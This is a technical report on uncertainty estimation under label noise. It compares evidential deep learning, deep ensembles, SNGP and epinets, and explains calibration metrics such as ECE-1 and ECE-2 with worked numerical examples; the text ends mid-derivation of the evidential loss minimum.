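# Evidential deep learning, deep ensembles, SNGP and epinets: calibration and accuracy under label noise

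## Label noise, calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

A neural network classifier assigns a probability to each possible class for an input, such as 70% cat and 25% dog for a photograph. These probabilities express some uncertainty, but they do not show how wrong they might be. This report covers four of the many methods proposed to add that information. Evidential deep learning (EDL) trains one network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of a network trained from different random starts, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) constrains a network's layers and ends in an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction. An epinet is a small network attached to a larger one. It takes a random index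 as an extra input, so different indices give different predictions.

All four methods learn from labels that are often noisy. How well a method handles the noise depends on what counts as the right answer.

### Disagreement and corruption

"Label noise" covers two situations that call for different predictions. In label disagreement, competent people give the same input different labels. For example, a tiny blurred picture might look like a cat to 60 people in 100 and like a dog to the other 40. In label corruption, each input has one correct label, but some of the training labels are wrong because a worker hurried or an experimenter swapped them on purpose.

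In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) distinguish human label variation, where annotators have valid reasons for their different labels, from annotation error, where the reasons are invalid. Labels alone would not have been enough to tell the two apart, so they asked annotators to explain each label and then judge whether the explanations were valid.

Disagreement and corruption are also usually modelled differently. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each input has its own distribution over the classes, from which every annotator independently draws a label. A good classifier should reproduce that distribution. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard model of corruption, a transition matrix whose entry (i, j) is the probability that an example of true class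 i is labelled j. With ten classes, symmetric noise at level 0.4 leaves the correct label in place 60% of the time and gives each of the nine wrong labels a probability of about 4.4%. Asymmetric noise moves labels between particular classes, such as truck and automobile.

Suppose pictures of a certain kind are labeled "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time. If the cause is disagreement, the correct prediction is 60/40. If the cause is corruption and the pictures show cats, the correct prediction is 100% cat, and a model that outputs 60/40 has learned the labeling mistakes.

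Ordinary training does not account for this. It minimises the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that the expected log-loss is lowest only when the model recovers the true conditional distribution of the labels. That distribution is the goal when the noise comes from disagreement, but when labels are corrupted, it includes the corruption. The most likely class may still be correct if the correct label remains the most common one.

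### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the label that remains even when the true label probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge of those probabilities. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a predictor that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. The coin may be fair, in which case 50% is exactly right, or the predictor may be averaging over two coins with opposite biases that it cannot tell apart.

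Some numbers help. Let half of the biased coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, use the law of total variance to split the uncertainty. Write f for a coin's true probability of heads and m for its average over the coins that receive the same prediction. Then

m(1 − m) = average of f(1 − f) + variance of f,

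where the left side is the total uncertainty, the average on the right is the aleatoric part and the variance of f is the epistemic part. The total is 0.25 either way. Fair coins split it into 0.25 and 0. The biased coins split it into 0.09 and 0.16. Had the coins been two-headed and two-tailed, all 0.25 would have been epistemic.

The terminology is not settled. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers use the two words inconsistently, and for more concepts than two words can cover. Epistemic uncertainty is often described as the uncertainty that more data would remove. An appendix to *JUCAL* (2026), for example, defines it as lack of knowledge about the process that generates the data, and adds that it is expected to shrink as training data accumulate. The same appendix notes that aleatoric uncertainty can also shrink if one measures additional features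 of the input.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot always be equated with reducible uncertainty. In its counterexample, the label equals a hidden binary variable that the training data never reveal. The uncertainty stays at log 2, that of a fair coin toss, however many examples arrive, yet one observation of a different kind removes it entirely. A more ordinary exception, and one that matters more for neural networks, is underfitting, in which a model fails to capture real structure in the data no matter how much data it has. A network too crude to separate the two kinds of biased coin will still predict 50% after a million flips, and more flips will not close the gap between its predictions and the true probabilities. That gap is the useful quantity to measure, whether or not more data can close it.

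### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. Johnson and colleagues define a calibrated model more generally as one that gives each input the average of the true probabilities over a group of inputs the model treats alike.

This definition allows the groups to be as coarse as we like. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class 10% for every picture is perfectly calibrated but useless. The coin predictor is also calibrated, whether the coins are fair or biased, but with the biased coins its prediction always differs from the true probability by 40 percentage points. The error that comes from grouping different inputs together is called the grouping loss. According to Johnson and colleagues, it can be bounded from below but is difficult to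 bound from above.

The usual benchmark figure is the expected calibration error of the most likely class, or top-label ECE. It rests on a condition that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes as slightly weaker than full calibration but more practical, since it ignores the probabilities of all the other classes. One sorts the n predictions into bins by confidence, then computes

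ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|,

where the sum runs over the bins, |B| is the number of predictions in bin B, acc(B) is the share of them that are correct and conf(B) is their average confidence. Take 100 invented predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
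| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. Overconfidence and underconfidence in different bins add up instead of cancelling.

"Correct" usually means agreement with a single reference label, which is a problem when people disagree about the label. Baan and colleagues tested this on pairs of English sentences, where 100 people had judged how the second sentence in each pair relates to the first. They took the majority vote as the correct answer and scored an oracle that outputs the annotators' exact distribution. The oracle always picks the majority class, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is below 1 wherever people disagree, which gave it an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had a better ECE of 0.14. Temperature scaling, which rescales a model's class scores by one constant, reduced RoBERTa's ECE to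 0.03 but only reduced its average distance from the annotators' distribution from 0.26 to 0.22. On this data, top-label ECE ranks the models in roughly the reverse order of how well they match the annotators.

The problem is the majority label. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, simulated a model that outputs the true probabilities and scored it against labels made by thresholding them. Its ECE was 0.1151 with both 500 and 10,000 examples. If the labels are instead drawn at random from the true probabilities, the ECE of such a model tends to zero as the sample grows. Leznik also claims that ECE favours overconfident models even with such random labels, but this does not follow, because ECE compares averages within a bin, not single predictions with single outcomes.

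### ECE-1 and ECE-2

Johnson and colleagues compare predictions with annotator frequencies instead of the majority label. Their first measure, ECE-1, treats each image-class pair as an item with a predicted probability and the fraction of annotators who chose that class. They sort the items by predicted probability, divide them into 100 bins of equal size, average the absolute gaps between each bin's mean prediction and mean fraction, and multiply by the number of classes. The result is a sum over classes and cannot exceed 2, since two lists of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total. Top-label ECE has a maximum of 1, so the two figures are not comparable.

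ECE-1 is still perfect for the predictor that groups the biased coins together. Detecting this grouping requires the model to output a variance as well. A model is second-order calibrated if, within each group of inputs that it treats alike, its prediction equals the average of the true probabilities and its variance equals their variance. (The full definition uses a covariance matrix over all classes.) The correct variance is 0 for the fair coins and 0.16 for the biased coins.

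ECE-2 measures the departure from this. It works like ECE-1, except that it bins items by the variance the model outputs and, in each bin, compares the average variance with the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

Suppose a model predicts 50% heads for many of the biased coins, with a variance of 0.01. Heads come up half the time, so ECE-1 is 0. The squared error is 0.4² = 0.16 for heads and the same for tails, so ECE-2 is 2 × |0.01 − 0.16| = 0.30. On fair coins, the same output would score 0.02. A model that predicted 50% for the biased coins with a variance of 0.16 would have an ECE-2 of 0, but it would be no more accurate. A model with large errors can therefore do well on ECE-2 if it estimates the size of those errors correctly.

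Computing ECE-2 requires at least two independent labels per input. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain why using the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast for each of a set of X-ray scans. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly do not. With one doctor's label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. A second independent label per scan distinguishes the cases, because ambiguous scans produce the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, while clear scans produce only 00 and 11.

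The same fact appears in the arithmetic. The squared error contains the square of the true probability, and two independent labels both fall on a class with exactly that probability. If k of K annotators chose a class and the model gave it probability q, Johnson and colleagues estimate the squared error as

q² − 2qk/K + k(k − 1) / (K(K − 1)).

With only one label there are no pairs, so the last term is undefined. With 50 annotators, 30 votes for a class and a prediction of 0.5, the estimate is 0.0051. Squaring the difference between the prediction and the vote share of 0.6 gives 0.01, about half of which is sampling noise among the annotators.

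Ciosek and colleagues compute a second-order calibration error by grouping inputs by predicted mean and variance together, then adding the error in the mean to the error in the second moment, so their values are not on the same scale as ECE-2.

KL divergence measures how far the predicted distribution q is from the annotators' distribution p. It is the sum over classes of p × log(p/q), and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The expected log-loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of the annotators' labels, so even a perfect model cannot reach zero log-loss on ambiguous images.

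### CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N

Measures like these require images that many people have labelled. Most of the evidence from such images is based on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, dog, truck and ship.

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had people relabel CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments from 2,571 participants, with 47 to 63 per image and an average of 51 (Johnson and colleagues describe this as at least 50). Most of the images are not very ambiguous. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that more than 80% of them score below 0.1 on a measure of label uncertainty, so a minority of images accounts for most of the disagreement.

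CIFAR-10N, by Wei and colleagues, has labels from three annotators for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. All three agreed on 60.27% of the images. Measured against the original CIFAR-10 labels, a single annotator's label is wrong about 18% of the time and the majority vote 9.03% of the time. A deliberately noisy set, which uses a wrong label wherever any annotator gave one, has an error rate of 40.21%. In CIFAR-10H, by Peterson and colleagues, a randomly chosen label is wrong only about 5% of the time. Peterson and colleagues set no time limit and removed participants who failed checks on easy images, whereas Wei and colleagues allowed two minutes for ten images and rejected only obvious spam. Some of the disagreement in CIFAR-10N is therefore probably due to carelessness.

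The same labels can thus be used to study either problem. Wei and colleagues take the original label as the truth and study corruption, while Johnson and colleagues take the annotators' distribution as the target and study disagreement. Human errors also reduce accuracy more than artificial ones. Wei and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the 40% noise set and reached 77.7% accuracy, against 86.7% when they generated the errors at random with the same transition matrix. People's errors cluster on particular images, whereas a transition matrix that depends only on the class spreads errors evenly across the images in each class.

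## How deep ensembles, SNGP and epinets produce a prediction and a variance

An ordinary image classifier outputs one class score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so scores of 2 for cat and 0 for dog give 88% and 12%. The classifier produces only one set of probabilities for each image, so there is no variance to calculate.

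Deep ensembles, SNGP and epinets produce many lists for the same image. In an ensemble they come from separate networks, in SNGP from random draws of the class scores, and in an epinet from random values of an extra input. The average of the lists is the prediction, and their variance, class by class, is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. (Evidential deep learning needs no draws, because its network outputs a distribution over class probabilities directly.)

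### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced deep ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They recommend training M = 5 copies of the network on the full training set, each with its own random starting weights and data order.

Different starting weights lead to different networks because the training loss has many separate minima. Older ensemble methods often made their members differ by bagging, which trains each member on a random sample of the data drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse.

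Take three invented members and one image:

| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Member 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Member 3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Sample variance | 0.190 | 0.153 | 0.003 |

The sample variance is the sum of squared distances from the mean, divided by M − 1. For cat, it is (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.19. Three members that gave cat 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would have the same mean of 0.6 but a variance of 0.01.

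The equation that split the uncertainty about a coin also works here if we compute the variance across members by dividing by M instead of M − 1. The total uncertainty for cat is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in both ensembles. It splits into 0.113 aleatoric and 0.127 epistemic when the members disagree strongly, and into 0.233 aleatoric and 0.007 epistemic when they nearly agree.

Johnson and colleagues used eight members and divided the sum of squared deviations by seven, which gives an unbiased estimate of the variance an infinitely large ensemble would have. With so few members, the estimate is rough. Its standard error for a single image is about half its value if the members' predictions are roughly normally distributed. The estimate describes the spread of individual networks, and the average of eight networks has one-eighth of that variance. The reported variance therefore overstates how much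 the ensemble's prediction varies with the random starts.

Averaging the members' predictions can improve the prediction even if the variance is not useful. Suppose the image in the table is a cat. The members' log-losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 2.30, with an average of 0.88, while the log-loss of the averaged prediction is 0.51. The averaged prediction's log-loss is never higher than the members' average log-loss, because the negative logarithm is convex.

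For regression, where the target is a number, each member outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If three members predict 4, 5 and 6, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 5 with a variance of 1 + 2/3 ≈ 1.67. A common shortcut is to train each member to output just one number and measure uncertainty by the spread of those numbers. On a small artificial dataset, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this gave worse uncertainty estimates than training each member to output a variance as well.

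### SNGP: keeping distances meaningful

The members of an ensemble can all be confident about an image unlike anything they trained on. A standard network's confidence depends on the input's distance from the boundary between classes, and an input unlike the training data can be far from that boundary. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, using two crescents of points in a plane, one per class. An ensemble of ten networks was uncertain near the boundary between the crescents but confident about a cluster of points far from both.

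SNGP uses one network and is designed to make uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. The justification is a worst-case argument that if an input lies outside the training domain and its label could be anything, the safest prediction gives every class the same probability. This argument does not cover familiar inputs with noisy labels, so good performance on those would be a side benefit.

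A network's final layer receives only the representation of the input, the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute. If those layers give a strange image the same representation as a cat image, no final layer can separate the two. SNGP therefore constrains the earlier layers.

The constraint relies on the structure of residual networks, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x and outputs x + g(x). If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, then by the triangle inequality, the distance between the outputs is between 1 − α and 1 + α times the original distance. With α = 0.1, twelve blocks multiply a distance by a factor between 0.28 and 3.1. With α = 0.5, the guarantee is very weak, because the factor can be anywhere from 0.0002 to 130.

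SNGP limits α by limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The usual activation functions do not stretch distances, so limiting the norm also limits the correction. At every training step, SNGP computes an estimate λ of the norm and, if λ exceeds a chosen limit c, multiplies the matrix by c/λ.

The guarantee requires a limit, c, below 1, but the image models use a higher one. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) set c to 6 for Wide ResNet, a standard image network, and Johnson and colleagues used the same value. Liu, Padhy and colleagues justify a loose limit partly because a tight one pushes each block towards leaving its input unchanged, which reduces accuracy. They also point out that the method controls the norm only imprecisely in convolutional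 layers, and that other components of the network rescale it. They recommend searching for the smallest limit that preserves accuracy.

Whether distances stay meaningful is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence on calibration is mixed. In the 2020 experiments, adding spectral normalisation to a network with the Gaussian process layer reduced top-label ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.029 to 0.018. In the 2022 experiments, ECE was 0.017 with or without spectral normalisation. The benefit was clearer for a language model that sorted user requests by intent, where ECE fell from 0.075 to 0.014.

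### SNGP: the Gaussian process layer

A Gaussian process treats the class scores of different inputs as jointly Gaussian, with a correlation that falls as the inputs get further apart. In SNGP the correlation is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the two inputs' representations. It is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3, so a training example provides a lot of information about nearby inputs and almost none about distant ones.

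Exact calculation is impractical. It requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per training example, which means 2.5 billion entries for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. SNGP approximates the process with random Fourier features:

φ(x) = √(2/D) × cos(W h(x) + b).

Here h(x) is the representation, W is a matrix of random draws from a standard normal distribution, and b is a list of random angles between 0 and 2π. W and b stay fixed throughout training. D is the number of features, usually 1,024.

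These features work because their dot product, φ(x)·φ(x′), is approximately the desired correlation. It averages terms of the form 2 cos(A) cos(B), each of which equals cos(A − B) + cos(A + B). The random angles in b make the second cosine average to zero. Averaging the first over the normal draws in W gives exactly exp(−d²/2).

The score of class k is then φ(x)·βₖ, where the weights βₖ come from ordinary training. The last layer has become a linear model, and statisticians have standard ways to describe uncertainty about the weights of a linear model. SNGP uses the Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. The distribution is narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply and wide in directions where the loss barely changes. Its covariance matrix is

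Cₖ = [ I + Σ pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) φᵢφᵢᵀ ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs over the training examples, pᵢₖ is the probability the model gives to class k for example i, and I is the identity matrix. The variance of the class score for a new input is φ(x)ᵀ Cₖ φ(x). Computing the matrix takes one pass through the training data at the end of training.

In a simplified case with two classes, n training images share the same feature vector, of length 1, and all the others are far away. For a new image with the same features, the variance of the score is 1 / (1 + n p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Without any such training images, the variance is 1, its starting value. With 100 of them and a prediction of 50%, it is 1/26, or 0.038. Multiplying this by the squared slope of the curve that converts scores to probabilities, (p(1 − p))² = 0.0625, gives the variance of the probability, 0.0024. The standard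 deviation is therefore 0.049, almost the same as the standard error of a proportion estimated from 100 coin tosses, 0.05. SNGP's variance thus resembles the sampling error of a label frequency, and it shrinks as the number of training images with similar features grows.

The training labels affect SNGP's covariance only through the trained model's predictions, which determine the weights pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ). *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025), which benchmarks SNGP against other methods, gives a simplified variance that omits these weights and is the same for every class. If the features are fixed, changing every training label would leave this variance unchanged.

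Each class has its own covariance matrix with about a million entries, so 1,000 classes would require about a billion. For tasks with many classes, Liu and colleagues use a single matrix for all of them, replacing pᵢₖ with the probability of the most likely class, p*. This matrix is a lower bound on the separate covariance matrices, although they describe it as an upper bound. No other class can have a probability above either p* or 1 − p*, so p*(1 − p*) is the largest of the weights, and larger weights give a smaller variance. If the top class has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.01, their weights are 0.09 and 0.0099, so the shared matrix can understate the variance of the unlikely class's score by a factor of up to about nine.

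### SNGP: from class scores to probabilities

The model now has a mean and a variance for each class score, but no exact formula for the average softmax of Gaussian scores. One solution is the mean-field approximation,

probabilities = softmax( scores / √(1 + λ × variance) ),

with λ commonly set to π/8, about 0.39. A larger variance shrinks the scores towards zero and the probabilities towards equality. For scores of 2 and 0, a variance of 1 lowers the top probability from 88% to 84%. The choice of λ matters: the default CIFAR-10 configuration that Johnson and colleagues adopted sets it to 20, which would lower the same probability to 61%.

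The alternative is to draw many sets of scores from the Gaussian, apply softmax to each and average the results. This takes little compute because the network runs only once. Liu and colleagues drew 10 samples in 2020, then switched to the mean-field formula in 2022 after finding that the two methods performed similarly.

However, the mean-field formula and sampling are not interchangeable for measuring epistemic uncertainty, because the formula returns one list of probabilities and no variance for them. Johnson and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 sets of scores and took both the mean and the variance of the resulting probabilities. Their comparison lists this method, the SNGP covariance head, as "SNGP Cov." It does not use λ.

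The plain SNGP prediction applies softmax to the mean scores and does not need the covariance. Training also uses these scores, and the covariance is computed afterwards. If all classes share one variance, including it softens the probabilities without changing which class is most likely. So any gain in accuracy over a standard network has to come from the constrained layers, the random features or the training settings. The covariance adjusts confidence by a different amount for each input and, with sampling, provides a variance for each class probability.

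The size of this adjustment depends partly on the kernel amplitude, a further constant in the full model that scales the variance. Liu and colleagues tune it by minimising the log-loss on held-out data and report that calibration is sensitive to it. They compare its role to that of the constant in temperature scaling.

SNGP's variance also covers only the last layer. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021), which adds a model of label noise to SNGP, says that SNGP captures model uncertainty only partially because it leaves out uncertainty about the network's parameters. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, SNGP misses the uncertainty between different solutions that training could have reached. An ensemble samples those solutions, and the two approaches can be combined by training several SNGP models.

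### Epinets

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) wanted the varied predictions of a large ensemble without training one. They define an epistemic neural network as any network that takes a random index z as an extra input. In an ensemble, z picks a member, but in an epinet it is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, so each image has infinitely many possible predictions.

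The class scores are the sum of three parts:

f(x, z) = base(x) + learned(φ(x), z) + prior(φ(x), z).

The base is a conventional network that ignores z, and φ(x) now stands for features from inside it, such as its last hidden layer. The learned part is a small network that takes φ(x) and the index z and outputs a matrix with one row per component of z and one column per class. It then multiplies this matrix by z to get one number per class. The prior part often has the same form, but its random weights never change.

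Training is almost the same as for an ordinary network, except that each step draws a few values of the index z for the batch of images and averages the log-loss of f(x, z) over them. Johnson and colleagues used five values per step. Because the loss is computed separately for each index, the model has to fit the labels at every index, and errors at one cannot offset errors at another.

Without the fixed prior part, the predictions could become the same for every index z at every input, because the learned part starts close to zero and the loss does not require it to depend on z. The prior part gives each index its own random error at the start. The learned part can learn to remove that error only where there are data, so the predictions still differ elsewhere.

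Suppose two classes, one of them cat, have equal base scores, and the correct probability of cat is 50%. At an input with many training examples nearby, the prior part adds 2 to the cat score at one index and subtracts 2 at another. After training, the learned part adds −2 and +2, so both indices predict 50%. At an input far from the data, the learned part might cancel only a quarter of the prior part's contribution, leaving +1.5 and −1.5, which give probabilities of 82% and 18%. The variance of the predictions across these two indices is about 0.10, compared with zero at the first input.

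The scale of the prior part therefore determines how much variance remains where data are scarce. Osband and colleagues call the prior part's design, initialisation and scaling essential for good performance. Johnson and colleagues used a scale of 4, which they copied from a published epinet for a different residual network.

An epinet's prediction and variance are the mean and variance of its softmax probabilities over many sampled indices. Johnson and colleagues sampled 1,000 per image. Epinets were designed for joint prediction, which gives the probability of several labels taken together. For the two kinds of biased coin, if half of the indices predict 90% heads and half predict 10%, the probability of two heads from the same coin is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin. The difference, 0.16, equals the variance across indices, so a good joint prediction for repeated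 labels of one input requires the right variance.

Osband and colleagues prove that in linear regression with Gaussian noise, a linear epinet approaches the exact Bayesian answer as the index gets longer. The proof requires a loss that adds a different random error to each label for each index. In their image experiments they use the ordinary log-loss without these errors, on the grounds that identical images in image benchmarks almost always get the same label.

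That assumption fails for CIFAR-10N, where annotators often disagree. For noisier problems, Osband and colleagues suggest a bootstrap, which leaves out a different random subset of the training examples for each index. Because the indices are then trained on different noisy labels, their predictions vary more, as they should when the labels are less informative. Johnson and colleagues trained their epinet with the ordinary log-loss, so they did not test the bootstrap version.

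### Frozen and jointly trained epinets

Researchers can add an epinet to a trained network or train the two together. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Osband and colleagues froze the weights of a trained network and trained only the epinet's learned part. The index had 30 components, and the learned part had 50 hidden units. The prior part also included small random networks that processed the image directly, so it could vary with details that the base network had discarded.

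Freezing the base network makes the method practical for large existing models. The base network's features and scores stay the same while the epinet learns, although the prediction averaged over indices can differ slightly from the base prediction.

Joint training updates the base network as well as the epinet. A "stop-gradient" rule treats φ(x) as a constant when the training algorithm computes its updates, which prevents the epinet from altering the base network through the features. The base still learns from the loss of the combined scores, which include the random prior errors, and the epinet has to adapt to features that keep changing. Johnson and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet and an epinet together from scratch, with 20 index components and no random networks acting on the image. In that design, two images with the same final features always receive the same prediction and variance.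 Their results therefore provide little evidence about an epinet on a frozen base, where joint training could not be the cause of a weak prediction.

### Cost

| Method | Networks trained | Forward passes per image | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M − 1 full copies |
| SNGP | 1 | 1, plus cheap draws of the scores | Fixed random features and a covariance matrix of about a million entries, shared or one per class |
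| Epinet | 1 base and a small added network | 1 through the base, then 1 through the small network per index | Learned and prior parts; total below two base networks on ImageNet |

Liu and colleagues (2020) found that on CIFAR-10, a single network took 3.91 milliseconds per image, SNGP 6.25 and a ten-member ensemble 38.10. SNGP took 60% longer than the single network there, 33% longer on CIFAR-100 and 67% longer for the language model. Ensemble members can run in parallel on separate machines, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

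The compute an epinet needs depends on the number of classes and indices. In the ImageNet version, the output layer of the learned part has 50 × 30 × 1,000 = 1.5 million weights, compared with about 25 million in ResNet-50, the smallest base network. Together with the matching prior part, this layer would need about 3 billion multiplications for 1,000 indices, close to the roughly 4 billion needed for one pass through ResNet-50. With ten classes and 20 index components, the same layer has only 10,000 weights, and the extra compute is negligible.

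### What each variance assumes

Each method's variance measures disagreement among the solutions it treats as plausible. For an ensemble, these are the networks trained from different random starts. For SNGP, they are the last-layer weights compatible with the training data, given one fixed set of features and a Gaussian prior. For an epinet, they are the functions left after the learned part has corrected the errors of the random prior. None of the three calculations compares a prediction with the true label probabilities.

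The variance is therefore informative only if the plausible solutions differ from each other about as much as they differ from the truth. Liu and colleagues note that if all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake, the ensemble makes it too. If the network cannot distinguish the two kinds of biased coin, every ensemble member predicts 50%, and an epinet built on that network's features predicts 50% at every index. SNGP's variance shrinks towards zero as the number of flips grows, as it did for the images that shared one feature vector. All three methods give a variance near 0, while the squared error is 0.16. Johnson and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulation where an ensemble and a Gaussian process classifier both became confident in curves that missed the true probabilities.

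The variance can also be large where the average prediction is accurate. In a deep ensemble, this can happen when the predictions of networks trained from different initializations scatter evenly around the truth. In an epinet, it can happen when the scale of the prior network is too large, which keeps the predictions for different indices far apart.

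## Theory: what the evidential loss teaches when labels disagree

Unlike the other three methods, evidential deep learning calculates its variance from a single output of a single network. This takes little compute, but it makes the variance depend entirely on the training loss. When annotators disagree, the standard loss favors a prediction that matches neither their labels nor the uncertainty the network outputs.

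### From network outputs to a distribution

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) replaces a classifier's final softmax with a non-negative function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. For each of the K classes, the network then outputs a number eₖ ≥ 0, called the evidence for that class. Adding 1 to each eₖ gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, αₖ = eₖ + 1, whose sum is S.

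A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. If every parameter is 1, all lists are equally likely. Larger parameters concentrate the distribution around its mean. The prediction for class k and its variance are

pₖ = αₖ / S,  variance = pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1).

Sensoy and colleagues also define an overall uncertainty u = K/S, which is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. In their example with ten classes, the network assigns evidence of 40 to one class and none to the others. The parameters are 41 for the favoured class and 1 for each of the other nine, which sum to S = 50 and give u = 0.2. The favoured class gets a probability of 0.82 with a variance of 0.0029, and each other class gets a probability of 0.02.

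The term "evidence" comes from counting labels. Suppose an image could belong to any of ten classes, and we start with a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are all 1. Each time we observe a label for the image, Bayes' rule adds 1 to that class's parameter. After 100 labels, half cat and half dog, the cat and dog parameters are 51 and the other eight are still 1. The mean probabilities are then 0.46 each for cat and dog and 0.009 for each other class. Uncertainty about the class probabilities shrinks as labels arrive, whether or not the labels agree.

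An EDL network learns to output numbers that minimise a loss, without counting anything. These numbers behave like counts only if the loss makes them do so.

### The loss

The loss for a training example has a part that measures fit to the label and a part that penalises misleading evidence. Sensoy and colleagues considered three versions of the fit. The one they recommend is the squared error, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution:

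Σ (yₖ − pₖ)² + Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1),

where yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The first sum is the squared error of the mean prediction, and the second is the total variance. The log form averages the log-loss over the same distribution and equals

ψ(S) − ψ(α_y),

where α_y is the parameter of the labelled class and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm for large numbers. The third version is log S − log α_y, the ordinary log-loss of the mean prediction. Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because the two logarithmic versions produced excessively high evidence and less stable results in their experiments.

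The penalty is

λ × KL( Dirichlet(α̃) ‖ Dirichlet(1, …, 1) ).

Here α̃ is the parameter list with the labelled class's parameter set to 1, so evidence for that class doesn't affect the KL divergence. Evidence for any other class moves the distribution away from uniform and raises the divergence. The weight λ grows from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data and then stays at 1.

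Sensoy and colleagues added the penalty so that the total evidence would shrink to zero for an example the network cannot classify correctly. They also proved that the squared error of the mean falls when evidence for the correct class grows, and when evidence for the strongest wrong class shrinks. Both results assume that the example has one correct label. If 50 annotators say cat and 50 say dog, evidence for dog is correct for half of the labels and misleading for the other half.

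### The minimum when labels disagree

If the network treats a group of images alike and their labels are drawn from a fixed distribution, then with enough data, training minimises the average loss over that distribution. The figures below come from calculating this minimum directly from the formulas of Sensoy and colleagues, with λ = 1 and the log form, not from experiments.

If all the labels agree, the penalty vanishes as long as the network gives no evidence to other classes. With ten classes and a parameter a for the labelled class, the remaining loss is

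1/a + 1/(a + 1) + … + 1/(a + 8).

This is 2.83 with no evidence and 0.20 with evidence of 40, and it keeps falling toward zero as the evidence grows. The prediction therefore approaches certainty, as it should.

A few contrary labels raise the average loss sharply. If the evidence for cat stays at 40 and the next label is dog, the log term is 4.48 and the penalty is 13.42, for a total of 17.9. If one label in 20 is dog, the dog labels contribute 0.89 to the average loss and the cat labels contribute 0.19. The network can lower the average by reducing its evidence for cat.

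To find the minimum, set the derivative of the average loss to zero. If only two labels occur, the parameter α of a class with label frequency π satisfies

π ψ′(α) − (1 − π)(α − 1) [ψ′(α) − ψ′(α + K − 1)] = ψ′(S),

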